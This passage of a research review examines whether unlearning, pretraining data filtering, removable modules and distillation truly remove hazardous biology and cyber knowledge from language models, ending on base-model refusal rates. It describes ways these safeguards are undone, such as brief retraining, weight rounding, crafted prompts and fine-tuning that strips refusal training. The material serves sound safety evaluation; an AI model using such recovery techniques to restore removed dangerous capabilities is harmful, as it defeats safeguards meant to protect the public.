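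The method that Li and colleagues introduced alongside the benchmark became known as RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. It works as follows:

1. Collect a "forget set" of hazardous text, such as research papers on dangerous viruses, and a "retain set" of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles. Neither set contains the test questions.
2. Keep an unchanged copy of the model for comparison.
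3. Pick one layer, a random vector u and a number c that sets its size.
4. Run text from both sets through the model. Let h(x) be the activation at that layer for a text x, and h₀(x) the activation in the unchanged copy. Then compute

   forget loss = ‖h(x) − c·u‖², for hazardous text

   retain loss = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖², for ordinary text

5. Adjust the weights to reduce the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where α sets how much the ordinary text counts, and repeat.

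After enough repetitions, hazardous text produces a meaningless activation at the chosen layer, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activation as before.

The random vector is the version in general use. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, called CUT, the target was the original activation plus a multiple of a "novice" vector. They obtained this vector by subtracting the activation for "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from the activation for "You are a novice at bioterrorism", and did the same for other topics. CUT gave these scores, in percent:

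| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. By this rough measure, the share of biology questions Zephyr could answer without guessing fell from 54% to 6%. Zephyr retained its general knowledge fairly well, although its scores on introductory virology and computer security also dropped sharply.

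Neither loss rewards the model for deleting a fact. The forget loss is low once the activations at one layer are wrong for hazardous text. Li and colleagues also found that updating only that layer and the two before it was enough, so the weights in all other layers did not change.

### Wrong answers and failed probes

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B. They describe a wrong choice on a multiple-choice question as "necessary but not sufficient" for successful unlearning. On a question about the risks of making RNA viruses, the model chose D instead of the correct answer, B, after both RMU and negative preference optimization (NPO). NPO trains a model to give the hazardous text a lower probability than it used to. When the model had to write out its answer, the RMU version wrote a nonsensical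 sentence and the NPO version repeated "@nate" over and over.

Across all questions, 70% of the original model's written answers contained the correct answer, compared with 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO. NPO looks better on this measure, but it also damaged the model's ability to follow instructions and solve math problems much more than RMU did. A model may still have the knowledge even if it can no longer write a sentence.

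Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the unlearned models' activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues took this as a sign that their method does not "merely mask or hide the information superficially".

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, give a counterexample to that inference. They used a tiny network that compresses 16 numbers into four and then reconstructs them. Each of the 16 numbers stands for a feature that may be present in the input. They trained the network to stop reporting one feature, B, while still reporting the others. Afterwards, given one input with B and one without, B's output ranked them correctly only 50.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. They then reset one number, the constant that the network adds to B's output, to its value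 before this training, and the figure rose to 81.5%. The information about B must still have been in the network, because the constant is the same for every input and so could not have supplied it.

This result follows partly from the setup, because the researchers had frozen the part of the network that represents the inputs. In a further experiment, they unfroze that part and trained the network on its other outputs. This weakened the information about B, so that a little added noise was enough to hide it, but did not remove it. A linear probe scored only 50.8%, as if the information were gone, while a more flexible probe, made of decision trees, scored 71.8%, down from 93.1% before the suppression. Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave in the same way, but their counterexample shows that a failed linear probe does not establish removal.

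### Where an edit works and where a fact is stored

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested an approach that might seem safer, which is to find the part of the model that stores a fact and change that part. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had learned. Each fact was located with causal tracing, a form of denoising that corrupts the subject of a sentence with random noise, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of", and then restores the normal activations at chosen layers. Layers seemed to carry the fact if restoring them brought back much of the probability of "Seattle".

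Next, they edited the weights at various layers to make the model give a false answer. The average edit achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there, but at the layer that editors normally use, they were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

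Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts instead of replacing them, but tracing was hardly more useful. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has built up in others. A successful edit therefore does not show that the edited layer stored the fact, and the original information may remain elsewhere. The same caution applies to RMU, which changes only three layers.

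### Relearning tests

Retraining is a more demanding test than questions or probes. A relearning test retrains the unlearned model briefly to see whether the knowledge returns faster than the model could learn it from scratch. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a striking case from Łucki and colleagues. An RMU model scored 29.9% on the WMDP biology questions. After retraining on five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, almost as high as the 64.4% it had scored before unlearning. Five pieces of harmless text can hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous biology. (Carefully chosen prompts can also bring back some unlearned knowledge.)

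Recovering the knowledge through retraining shows that it survived unlearning, but only if the retraining could not have taught it again. A failure to recover the knowledge shows even less, because other data, a different learning rate or a longer run might have succeeded.

One way to avoid teaching the answers is to retrain on text that has little to do with them. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) provides retraining texts at three distances from the unlearned subject. For WMDP, these are text related to the hazardous topics, general college biology, and 20 paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler Latin. Any knowledge that returns after training on the filler must have been in the model already.

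Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, chose a different solution, which allows much more retraining. They start from a strict formal definition of removal, under which the final weights and the answer share no information. For example, unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 if the final weights would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the true year been 1949.

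To test this, they unlearned a set of facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They retrained the model on four-fifths of these facts (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining fifth (157 questions). The retraining should not teach the model the test facts, but it may undo whatever was hiding them, since the same unlearning hid both groups. The measure is

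recovery rate = unlearned model's score ÷ original model's score

where both scores are on the test facts, after the same retraining.

They tried three methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and other text well. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, including some WMDP questions, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. In one experiment, RMU damaged the model so badly that its score on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, yet retraining still recovered much of what it was supposed to forget.

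The results were different for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model in a short round of additional training. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods were below 35%. Guessing would account for most of that, because a model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2% on the test facts after the same retraining. So those two methods may have removed the birthdays, or they may have hidden them in a way that this retraining did not undo. Either way, facts taught in a short round of additional training seem easier to unlearn than facts from pretraining, so tests that use such newly taught facts can make a method look better than it is.

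A further experiment shows that the test can find hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, so the knowledge had to still be in the model. Retraining raised its score on the unlearned birthdays from 35% to 83%, far above the 31.2% scored by the model that had never learned them.

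The comparison with a model that never learned the facts covers only the birthdays, not the pretraining facts, where recovery rates were highest. The conclusion about pretraining facts therefore depends on how well the researchers separated the test facts from the others. The researchers also acknowledge that retraining could fail to recover facts if each were hidden in a different part of the model. The design does not suit skills such as programming, because practice on one part of a skill helps with the rest.

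### Tests that teach the answers

Feng and colleagues think many unlearning tests have the problem that Deeb and Roger tried to avoid. They tested this with TOFU, a widely used benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Phi-1.5, a small language model, came out before TOFU, so it could not have known anything about these authors. Feng and colleagues trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of them. Its score on the remaining questions rose significantly, even though the facts about one author should reveal nothing about another. The questions must share patterns that help a model pick the right option. A relearning test on these questions could therefore appear to recover knowledge that the model never had.

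They raise a similar doubt about prompts. A 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits. Recording the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the prompt could in principle contain those answers. In one test, adding a prompt raised an ordinary model's WMDP biology score from 39.9% to 53.8%. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented authors, because a prompt with room for the answers may not contain them, and the ordinary model may have known more biology than its first score showed.

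A model's score also depends on how it is asked to answer. A tester can take the letter (A, B, C or D) or the full option text to which the model assigns the highest probability, or let the model write freely. With an added prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when it wrote its answers. After retraining, unlearned models returned to roughly their original scores by letter but not by full text, especially those unlearned with NPO.

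These differences can make unlearning look less or more effective than it was. A model might regain its score on multiple-choice questions answered by letter because it has learned to pick likely options, so the test would understate how well unlearning worked. Or the knowledge might still be present but blocked when the model has to write full text, so a full-text test would overstate how well unlearning worked.

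Feng and colleagues propose two principles for testing. "Minimal information injection" means that a test should add as little information to the model as possible, and they recommend that testers report how much they allowed. "Downstream task awareness" means that a test should cover the ways people will actually use the model, so testers should report results for several answer formats.

Their criticism weakens many reports that unlearning has failed, but it does not show that unlearning works. It is weaker against Deeb and Roger's birthday experiments, because the model that had never learned the birthdays shows how much the retraining could teach.

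### Rounding and indirect questions

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, can partly reverse unlearning without adding any information about the unlearned facts. Unlearning often makes only small changes to the weights, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and rounding can erase them. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53 and quantization rounds to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.5.

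*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models with 8 billion to 32 billion weights. It took questions that the models no longer answered correctly after unlearning and counted how many they answered correctly after rounding. For direct questions, the share was 78% to 87% after NPO or gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly, and 18% to 59% after RMU. Because the test included only questions the models were getting wrong, any change to a model, even a random one, could raise the share a little. That might explain some of the low figures but is unlikely to explain those around 80%.

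Rounding a model's weights does not always recover unlearned knowledge. When Fan and colleagues rounded the weights of a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books through NPO, its score for knowledge of the books rose from 2.1 to 30.3. On WMDP, the scores after NPO and RMU stayed at 26% to 28% after the same rounding. A tester who tried only rounding on WMDP might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but Deeb and Roger's retraining recovered most of it after RMU.

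Qian and colleagues also asked indirect questions, which require more than one fact to answer. For example, a model that no longer names a man's country of citizenship may still name the continent that country is on. Unlearning often worked less well on such questions. With one method on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by 63.5% on questions that follow a chain of facts but by only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. The benchmark includes three ways of recovering knowledge, one of which is rounding. The recovery rate was higher for indirect questions than for direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons across all models, unlearning methods and recovery methods.

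Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses direct recall and leaves the connections between facts largely intact. That may be right, but some indirect questions are easier to guess because they have fewer possible answers, as with continents compared to countries. The study did not test a model that had never learned the facts, which would have shown how much guessing contributes.

### Models that never learned the facts

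The "gold standard," according to Hu and colleagues, is to check whether the unlearned model matches one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. This is rarely practical for large models because training is expensive, the original data may be unavailable, and it can be hard to tell which data gave the model the knowledge.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, made the comparison on a small scale. They took nine models with up to 1.7 billion weights and trained each on two groups of invented facts, one to forget later and one to keep. They also trained a reference version of each model on the same data without the facts to forget. Repeated runs gave them 45 cases, in which they produced 820 unlearned models by various methods.

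Researchers who have a reference model that never learned the facts often compare it with the unlearned model on the sentences used in training. Yang and Yeung found this misleading, because matching the reference on those sentences was not sufficient to show that the facts were forgotten. When they reworded the facts, unlearned models that had done well in the usual comparison still gave them a much higher probability than the reference model did. The average gap was 2.82 in log-probability, or a factor of about 17.

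The reference is also less exact than "gold standard" suggests. When Yang and Yeung retrained it with different random choices, its results on individual facts typically shifted by up to 0.93, and by up to 2.92 in one family of models. A smaller difference between an unlearned model and the reference does not show that the unlearned model has kept anything.

Yang and Yeung also developed a test that needs no reference. It compares the probabilities the unlearned model gives to the forgotten facts and to invented facts of the same kind that it never saw. The test adjusts for how the model rated both before any of this training. If the forgotten facts still get a higher probability than the invented ones, the model has kept some knowledge. The test correctly rejected the models that still knew the facts in all 45 cases, and accepted the reference in 44. Yang and Yeung describe passing it as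 necessary but not sufficient. Only 28% of the unlearned models that passed were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent.

Yang and Yeung then tried to fool their own tests by taking a model that knew the facts and subtracting 10 from the logits of the answers. This makes the answers far less likely to appear but removes no knowledge. In 12 of the 45 cases, the model passed every test based on outputs, including a comparison with the reference on reworded facts, because the subtraction happened to bring the answers' probabilities close to those of a model that had never learned the facts. Even a good reference is therefore not enough if testers look only at outputs. Yang and Yeung expect that retraining would reveal the remaining knowledge, because a model that already knows the facts should relearn them almost instantly.

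TOFU had the opposite problem. A reference model that had never seen a tenth of TOFU's fictional authors predicted the answers about them much better than it would predict answers to entirely new questions, presumably because all the answers have a similar style. Yang and Yeung's test therefore rejected every unlearned model, because it required more ignorance than the reference model itself had. The right standard is the performance of a model that never saw the data, which can be well above chance for facts that are easy to infer.

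### The comparison that would support removal

To support a claim of removal, a developer needs three models: the original, the unlearned one, and one that never learned the facts. All three should undergo the same retraining on other facts before the test. Suppose that the unlearned model scores 27% before retraining. These invented scores show what might happen afterwards:

| Explanation | Original | Unlearned | Never taught |
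|---|---|---|---|
| The knowledge was gone | 66% | 31% | 30% |
| The knowledge was hidden | 66% | 62% | 30% |
| The retraining taught the answers | 66% | 62% | 61% |

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, which uses only the first two models, is 94% in both the second and third rows. In the top row it is 47%, although the unlearned model recovered almost nothing. The third model makes it possible to correct for this:

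share recovered = (unlearned − never taught) / (original − never taught)

This gives 3% in the top row and 89% in the middle row. In the bottom row, the original model scores only five points higher than the model that never learned the facts, so the test cannot distinguish hidden knowledge from knowledge that is gone. In Deeb and Roger's experiment with deliberately hidden birthdays, the share recovered was roughly 78%, if we use the model's 98% score before unlearning as the original's level.

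A low share of recovered knowledge supports a claim of removal only for the recovery methods the developer tried. The claim is stronger if the result also holds after the model's weights are rounded, on reworded and indirect questions, and when the model writes its answers in full. Any remaining gap between the unlearned model and a model trained without the data should be no larger than the gap between two models trained separately without the data.

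A version that needs less compute might use invented facts. A developer could mix some into the pretraining data, keep others of the same kind out, and later unlearn the included ones. If, after retraining, the model did no better on the unlearned facts than on the excluded ones, the unlearning method would have passed a fair test without a second large model. Planting the facts in pretraining matters because Deeb and Roger found it much easier to unlearn birthdays that they had added afterwards. But hazardous knowledge is spread over many documents and connected to much else that the model knows, so a method that removes isolated invented facts might not remove it.

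A model that never learned the hazardous knowledge itself would require a separate pretraining run on data without the dangerous material. A developer that had such a model could release it instead of one that has undergone unlearning.

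## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Data filtering means removing documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so that the model never reads them. It seems a better basis for an inability argument than unlearning, because the model has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. But a filter acts on documents, and the argument is about harm. Three claims have to connect the two:

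1. The removed documents were necessary for the model to acquire the knowledge.
2. The knowledge is necessary for the dangerous capability.
3. The model's capability is necessary for a person to do the harm.

The argument for filtering assumes that a model needs the documents to acquire the knowledge, that it needs the knowledge to have the capability, and that a person needs a capable model to do the harm. If any of these claims is false, the argument fails. The model may have learned the same facts from documents the filter missed, it may look them up or work them out, or the person may manage with a textbook. A developer who wants to show only that its own model won't lead to harm doesn't need the last claim, but then the filter may not have made anyone safer.

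Most experiments test only whether the documents were necessary for the knowledge.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. All had the same design and were trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more academic text and instructions than the rest. Because only the filtering differed, comparing the models gives the kind of evidence needed to credit filtering with an effect.

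A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 of the papers on hazardous biology that the makers of the WMDP benchmark had collected, and a program searched every training document for the terms. About nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of them and were kept. The program flagged the rest, which made up 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the last stage. The "strong" filter deleted all the flagged documents. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage, but in the last stage it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. On labelled test documents, the list of terms flagged 98% of the hazardous ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, even with the classifier in both stages.

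Before using WMDP's biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues checked whether a model could answer them without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest option scored 46%. When three other models saw only the options without the question, all three chose the right one on 405 questions, about a third of the total. The researchers dropped these, leaving 868. For a second test of 1,076 questions, they computed the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the other options, and took the most probable as its choice. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

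| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

When each answer was scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, but on multiple choice they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead is probably skill at spotting likely options. In a failed attempt to improve on filtering, the researchers added AI-written documents full of false claims about hazardous biology, and the models' scores often went up. False claims can hardly teach true answers, so the scores must partly measure something besides knowledge. After extra practice on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions, a filtered model and the unfiltered one each gained about two points, so the filtered models were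 not simply worse at the format.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the removed documents, taken together, were necessary for most of this knowledge. Any one of them may have been unnecessary, because others may state the same fact, like the parts of the "or" circuit. The experiment gives weaker evidence that a filter would work against a real threat, because the list of terms came from the same collection of papers as some of the exam questions, and a developer worried about an uncatalogued danger would have no such list.

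Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, made a similar comparison at Anthropic and found a smaller effect. Their filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small language model rated every document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction, measured from the 25% that guessing would give:

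(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

So the model kept two-thirds of its lead over guessing after filtering. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed 50% of the lead on multiple choice and 84% when the answers were scored separately. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model also had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, and they left it to later work to find out how much of the removed knowledge could be recovered through further training or prompting.

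Their results also show how hard it is to predict whether a filter will work. The classifier that did best on AI-written test documents needed too much compute to run on everything, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a less demanding classifier had flagged. Models trained on the data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

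Filtering may work only for some kinds of unwanted behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can learn to be rude without any particular document. If so, the removed documents can be necessary for a model to learn a fact about a virus, but are hardly necessary for it to produce insults.

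### Teaching the filtered models what they missed

O'Brien and colleagues next trained their models on the hazardous papers, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, to measure how much data an attacker would have to supply. Unlike a relearning test, this training was meant to teach the models new knowledge, so a higher score would not show that the filter had missed anything.

The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. For comparison, the researchers had applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model after pretraining. This method scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. A little training on the hazardous papers restored that model's original score, and so did training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The Wikipedia result is the clearest sign that the filtered models had nothing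 to recover, because that text could not have taught them the answers.

Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many either. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands.

### Removable parameters

A filter works only on documents that somebody has identified as dangerous. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, left the documents in and tried to control where the model stored what it learned from them. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology in three steps:

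1. In every layer, set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons.
2. When the model reads an article labelled as biology, change only the weights that were set aside. On a tenth of the other articles, switch those weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. After training, set those weights to zero.

The developer then has to claim that certain weights, rather than certain documents, are necessary for the knowledge. This claim about ablation can fail, as described earlier for components with backups, if other weights have learned biology too. To check, after removing the weights, Shilov and colleagues trained the model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model with nothing removed. This took 350 steps. A model trained without articles labelled as biology needed 325, and one trained without medicine,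 chemistry and earth science as well needed 350. Removing the weights was therefore about as hard to undo as filtering the data, whereas a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU needed only 50 steps.

The method made training on general knowledge about 5% or 6% less efficient. Its advantage is that it copes better with labelling mistakes. In a smaller model that read children's stories in English and Spanish, the weights that were meant to stay free of Spanish read 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. They learned about as much from it as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the amount. Once the labelled text has made the set-aside weights good at Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those same weights. (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which filters tokens instead of whole documents, also reports that the labels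 need not be perfect.)

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could keep the virology module for a trusted laboratory and remove it for everyone else. They scored removal as the fraction of its training that an ordinary model, trained on all the data, needed to predict the text equally well, so a score of 1 means no removal. When only half of the data had labels, the score on the removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, because the filter let the unlabelled documents through. Even good removal does not bring the score to zero, because a model can predict much of a virology paper from its general knowledge of English.

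Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. With both filtering and modules, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subject. But they add that the larger models were still better at that subject in absolute terms. An inability argument depends on absolute ability, because that determines how much the model can help an attacker. A larger filtered model could therefore be more dangerous than a smaller unfiltered one, even though the filter appears to work better at the larger size.

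Both experiments measured how well models predict text, and neither tested a dangerous ability. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that the company has not used the modules in any production model, and that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Developers may be able to get the benefits of filtering without filtering the training data. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities that an existing model (the teacher) gives to each possible next token. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether matching outputs is enough to get these benefits. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate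 the English-only model until the two models' outputs were almost identical in both languages.

When they taught Korean to both models, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Behaving like a model that never learned Korean was therefore not sufficient for having no knowledge of it. This supports Yang and Yeung's warning about tests that measure only outputs.

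A developer who needs unlearning won't usually have a clean model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore used standard methods to unlearn Korean from the bilingual model, then distilled the result into a student with random weights. The student relearned Korean much more slowly than its teacher, and with some methods almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. They had to label less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Distillation could even use Korean text, because the student learned from the teacher's uninformative predictions and not from the text itself. So removing documents is one way to keep a model ignorant of their contents, but it isn't necessary.

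Training a student from scratch is expensive. To save computation, the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the size of the noise. With α at zero, the student begins as an exact copy, and with both at 1 it begins from random weights. A higher α made the knowledge harder to restore, but the damage to the student took more training to repair. At the strongest settings, the student resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation.

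The results were weaker on WMDP, where Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B with α at 0.25. Hazardous knowledge came back more slowly than after unlearning alone, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the small amount of distillation, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but for now the best evidence comes from experiments on Korean and on multiplication and division, in small models built for the purpose.

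### Looking up or working out the missing facts

A model with no knowledge of a subject may still be able to help with it by using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the hazardous papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, which led the project. Knowledge in the weights was therefore not necessary for answering the questions.

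The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so the result does not show that a filtered model could use a collection of papers to plan something dangerous. But it does mean that if the missing facts are public, filtering alone can't support an inability argument for a model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can use a search tool could find the papers without the model, so the model would add little. That seems right for a single fact in a single paper, but it is less convincing when the hard part is knowing what to search for, combining many papers, or explaining them to a beginner. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no defence tested worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

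A model can also infer facts that no training document states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning. They found such inference unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. Even so, removing every document that states a fact may leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it.

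*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a direct test of reconstruction. The experimenter removes a known result, such as an efficient algorithm for finding a string in a text, from a model, along with the result's "forget-closure", which covers paraphrases, supporting lemmas and any chain of facts that leads to it. The model then has to derive the result again from only basic axioms and tools, and the experimenter evaluates the attempt with a proof checker or a hidden set of tests. Yang wants to find out whether models discover things or merely remember them, but has not run the experiment.

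A successful derivation would show that the capability did not require the stored knowledge. A failure would show less, because a stronger model, or the same model with better tools or more time, might succeed. The result would also depend heavily on what the experimenter removed. The model may succeed by remembering a paraphrase that was left in, or fail because the forget-closure was so broad that it took out ordinary background knowledge. Developers who filter training data have the same difficulty, since a filter broad enough to prevent derivation could remove much of the biology that makes a model useful to doctors and scientists.

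How far a model can get by reasoning depends on the subject. Recent models have solved open problems in mathematics, whose solutions were in no document, so a strong model could probably rederive a mathematical result that a filter removed. But people learned many facts about particular viruses by experiment, and nobody could deduce those facts from general principles. The claim that the capability requires the knowledge is most believable for facts like these, provided the model can't look them up.

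### Whether people need the model's help

The last claim is about people, so benchmarks for models can't test it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices attempted complex biological tasks in a physical laboratory, with or without access to language models. Access did not improve completion of the main sequence of tasks, but so few people in either group completed it that little can be inferred from the trial about how large an effect might exist. Novices with access needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does.

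On a computer, the help made a much bigger difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with ordinary internet access got about 5% of answers right, compared with just over 17% for those who also had language models. Tian and Pearl's formula gives a rough probability of necessity:

(17 − 5) / 17 = 71%

So about seven in ten of the assisted group's correct answers depended on the models, if the groups were otherwise alike and the models never led anyone away from a right answer. The second assumption may not always hold. On one test of long-form answers about virology, the assisted novices scored 0.534 and the unassisted novices 0.582, although the difference could be due to chance.

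The two results are compatible, since knowing the right answer is not sufficient for doing the laboratory work. But if novices do no better in the laboratory with an unfiltered model, the model is less dangerous than its benchmark scores suggest, and filtering it would prevent less harm. A null result therefore weakens the case for filtering a model even as it reassures a developer about releasing it. However, the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

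Neither study compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one. A trial could test all three claims together by giving one group no model, another a filtered model and a third an unfiltered model. If the filtered group did no better than the group without a model, while the unfiltered group did much better, the filter would have removed the help that mattered. If both groups with models did equally well, at least one of the claims would be false for those tasks, even if the filtered model scored no better than chance on WMDP.

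### Raising the cost of harm

Defenders of filtering reply that it can be worthwhile without making harm impossible. EleutherAI says it aims for resistance to tampering, not robustness, and hopes this will be enough against people who lack data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. An attacker who wants to teach a filtered model the missing subject might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts, and dangerous material may be harder to assemble than WMDP's proxies for it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

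Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people would succeed in doing some harm with an unfiltered model. A filter keeps the necessary knowledge out of the model in 90 of these cases. In half of the 90, the model can neither look up nor work out what is missing, which leaves 45. In a third of the 45, the person has no other source of help, so the filter prevents 15 of the 100 harms. That reduction would not prove that the harm cannot occur, but it would be well worth 1% more computation if the model loses nothing else of value. Even a perfect filter would prevent only about 17 harms in this example, so a developer would gain more by restricting what the model can look up than by improving the filter.

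This reply changes the developer's argument. It treats the filter as a safeguard that makes misuse harder, so the developer has to say which attackers it would stop and how much effort they would need to get past it. The case seems strongest for models whose weights are public, because an attacker can remove refusal training or circuit breaking with little effort but has to find data to undo a filter. A company that runs its own model can also screen requests, and it could keep the dangerous material in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can search. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this arrangement, which relies on filtered models being able to use information they weren't trained on when it is supplied in context.

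## What safety fine-tuning is necessary and sufficient for

Safety fine-tuning is meant to change what a model does with its knowledge while leaving that knowledge in place, unlike filtering and unlearning, which are meant to limit what the model knows. It comes after pretraining and usually combines examples of good answers for the model to copy with training that rewards the answers people or other models prefer. Developers credit it with much of a released model's good behaviour. Whether they are right, whether fine-tuning is enough, and how little it takes to undo it are separate questions.

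### Refusals without fine-tuning

Base models can refuse harmful requests even though they have only learned to continue text. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat version of each. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

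Someone who looked only at the chat models might credit fine-tuning with all of their refusals. The comparison with the base models supports only about half of that credit. By Tian and Pearl's formula, and assuming that fine-tuning never turned a refusal into an answer, it was necessary for

(90 − 48) / 90 = 47%

of the chat models' refusals. It was sufficient on (90 − 48) / (100 − 48), or 81%, of the requests that the base models had not refused. The first figure may be too high, because the researchers counted refusals by their opening phrases and a base model may refuse in other words.

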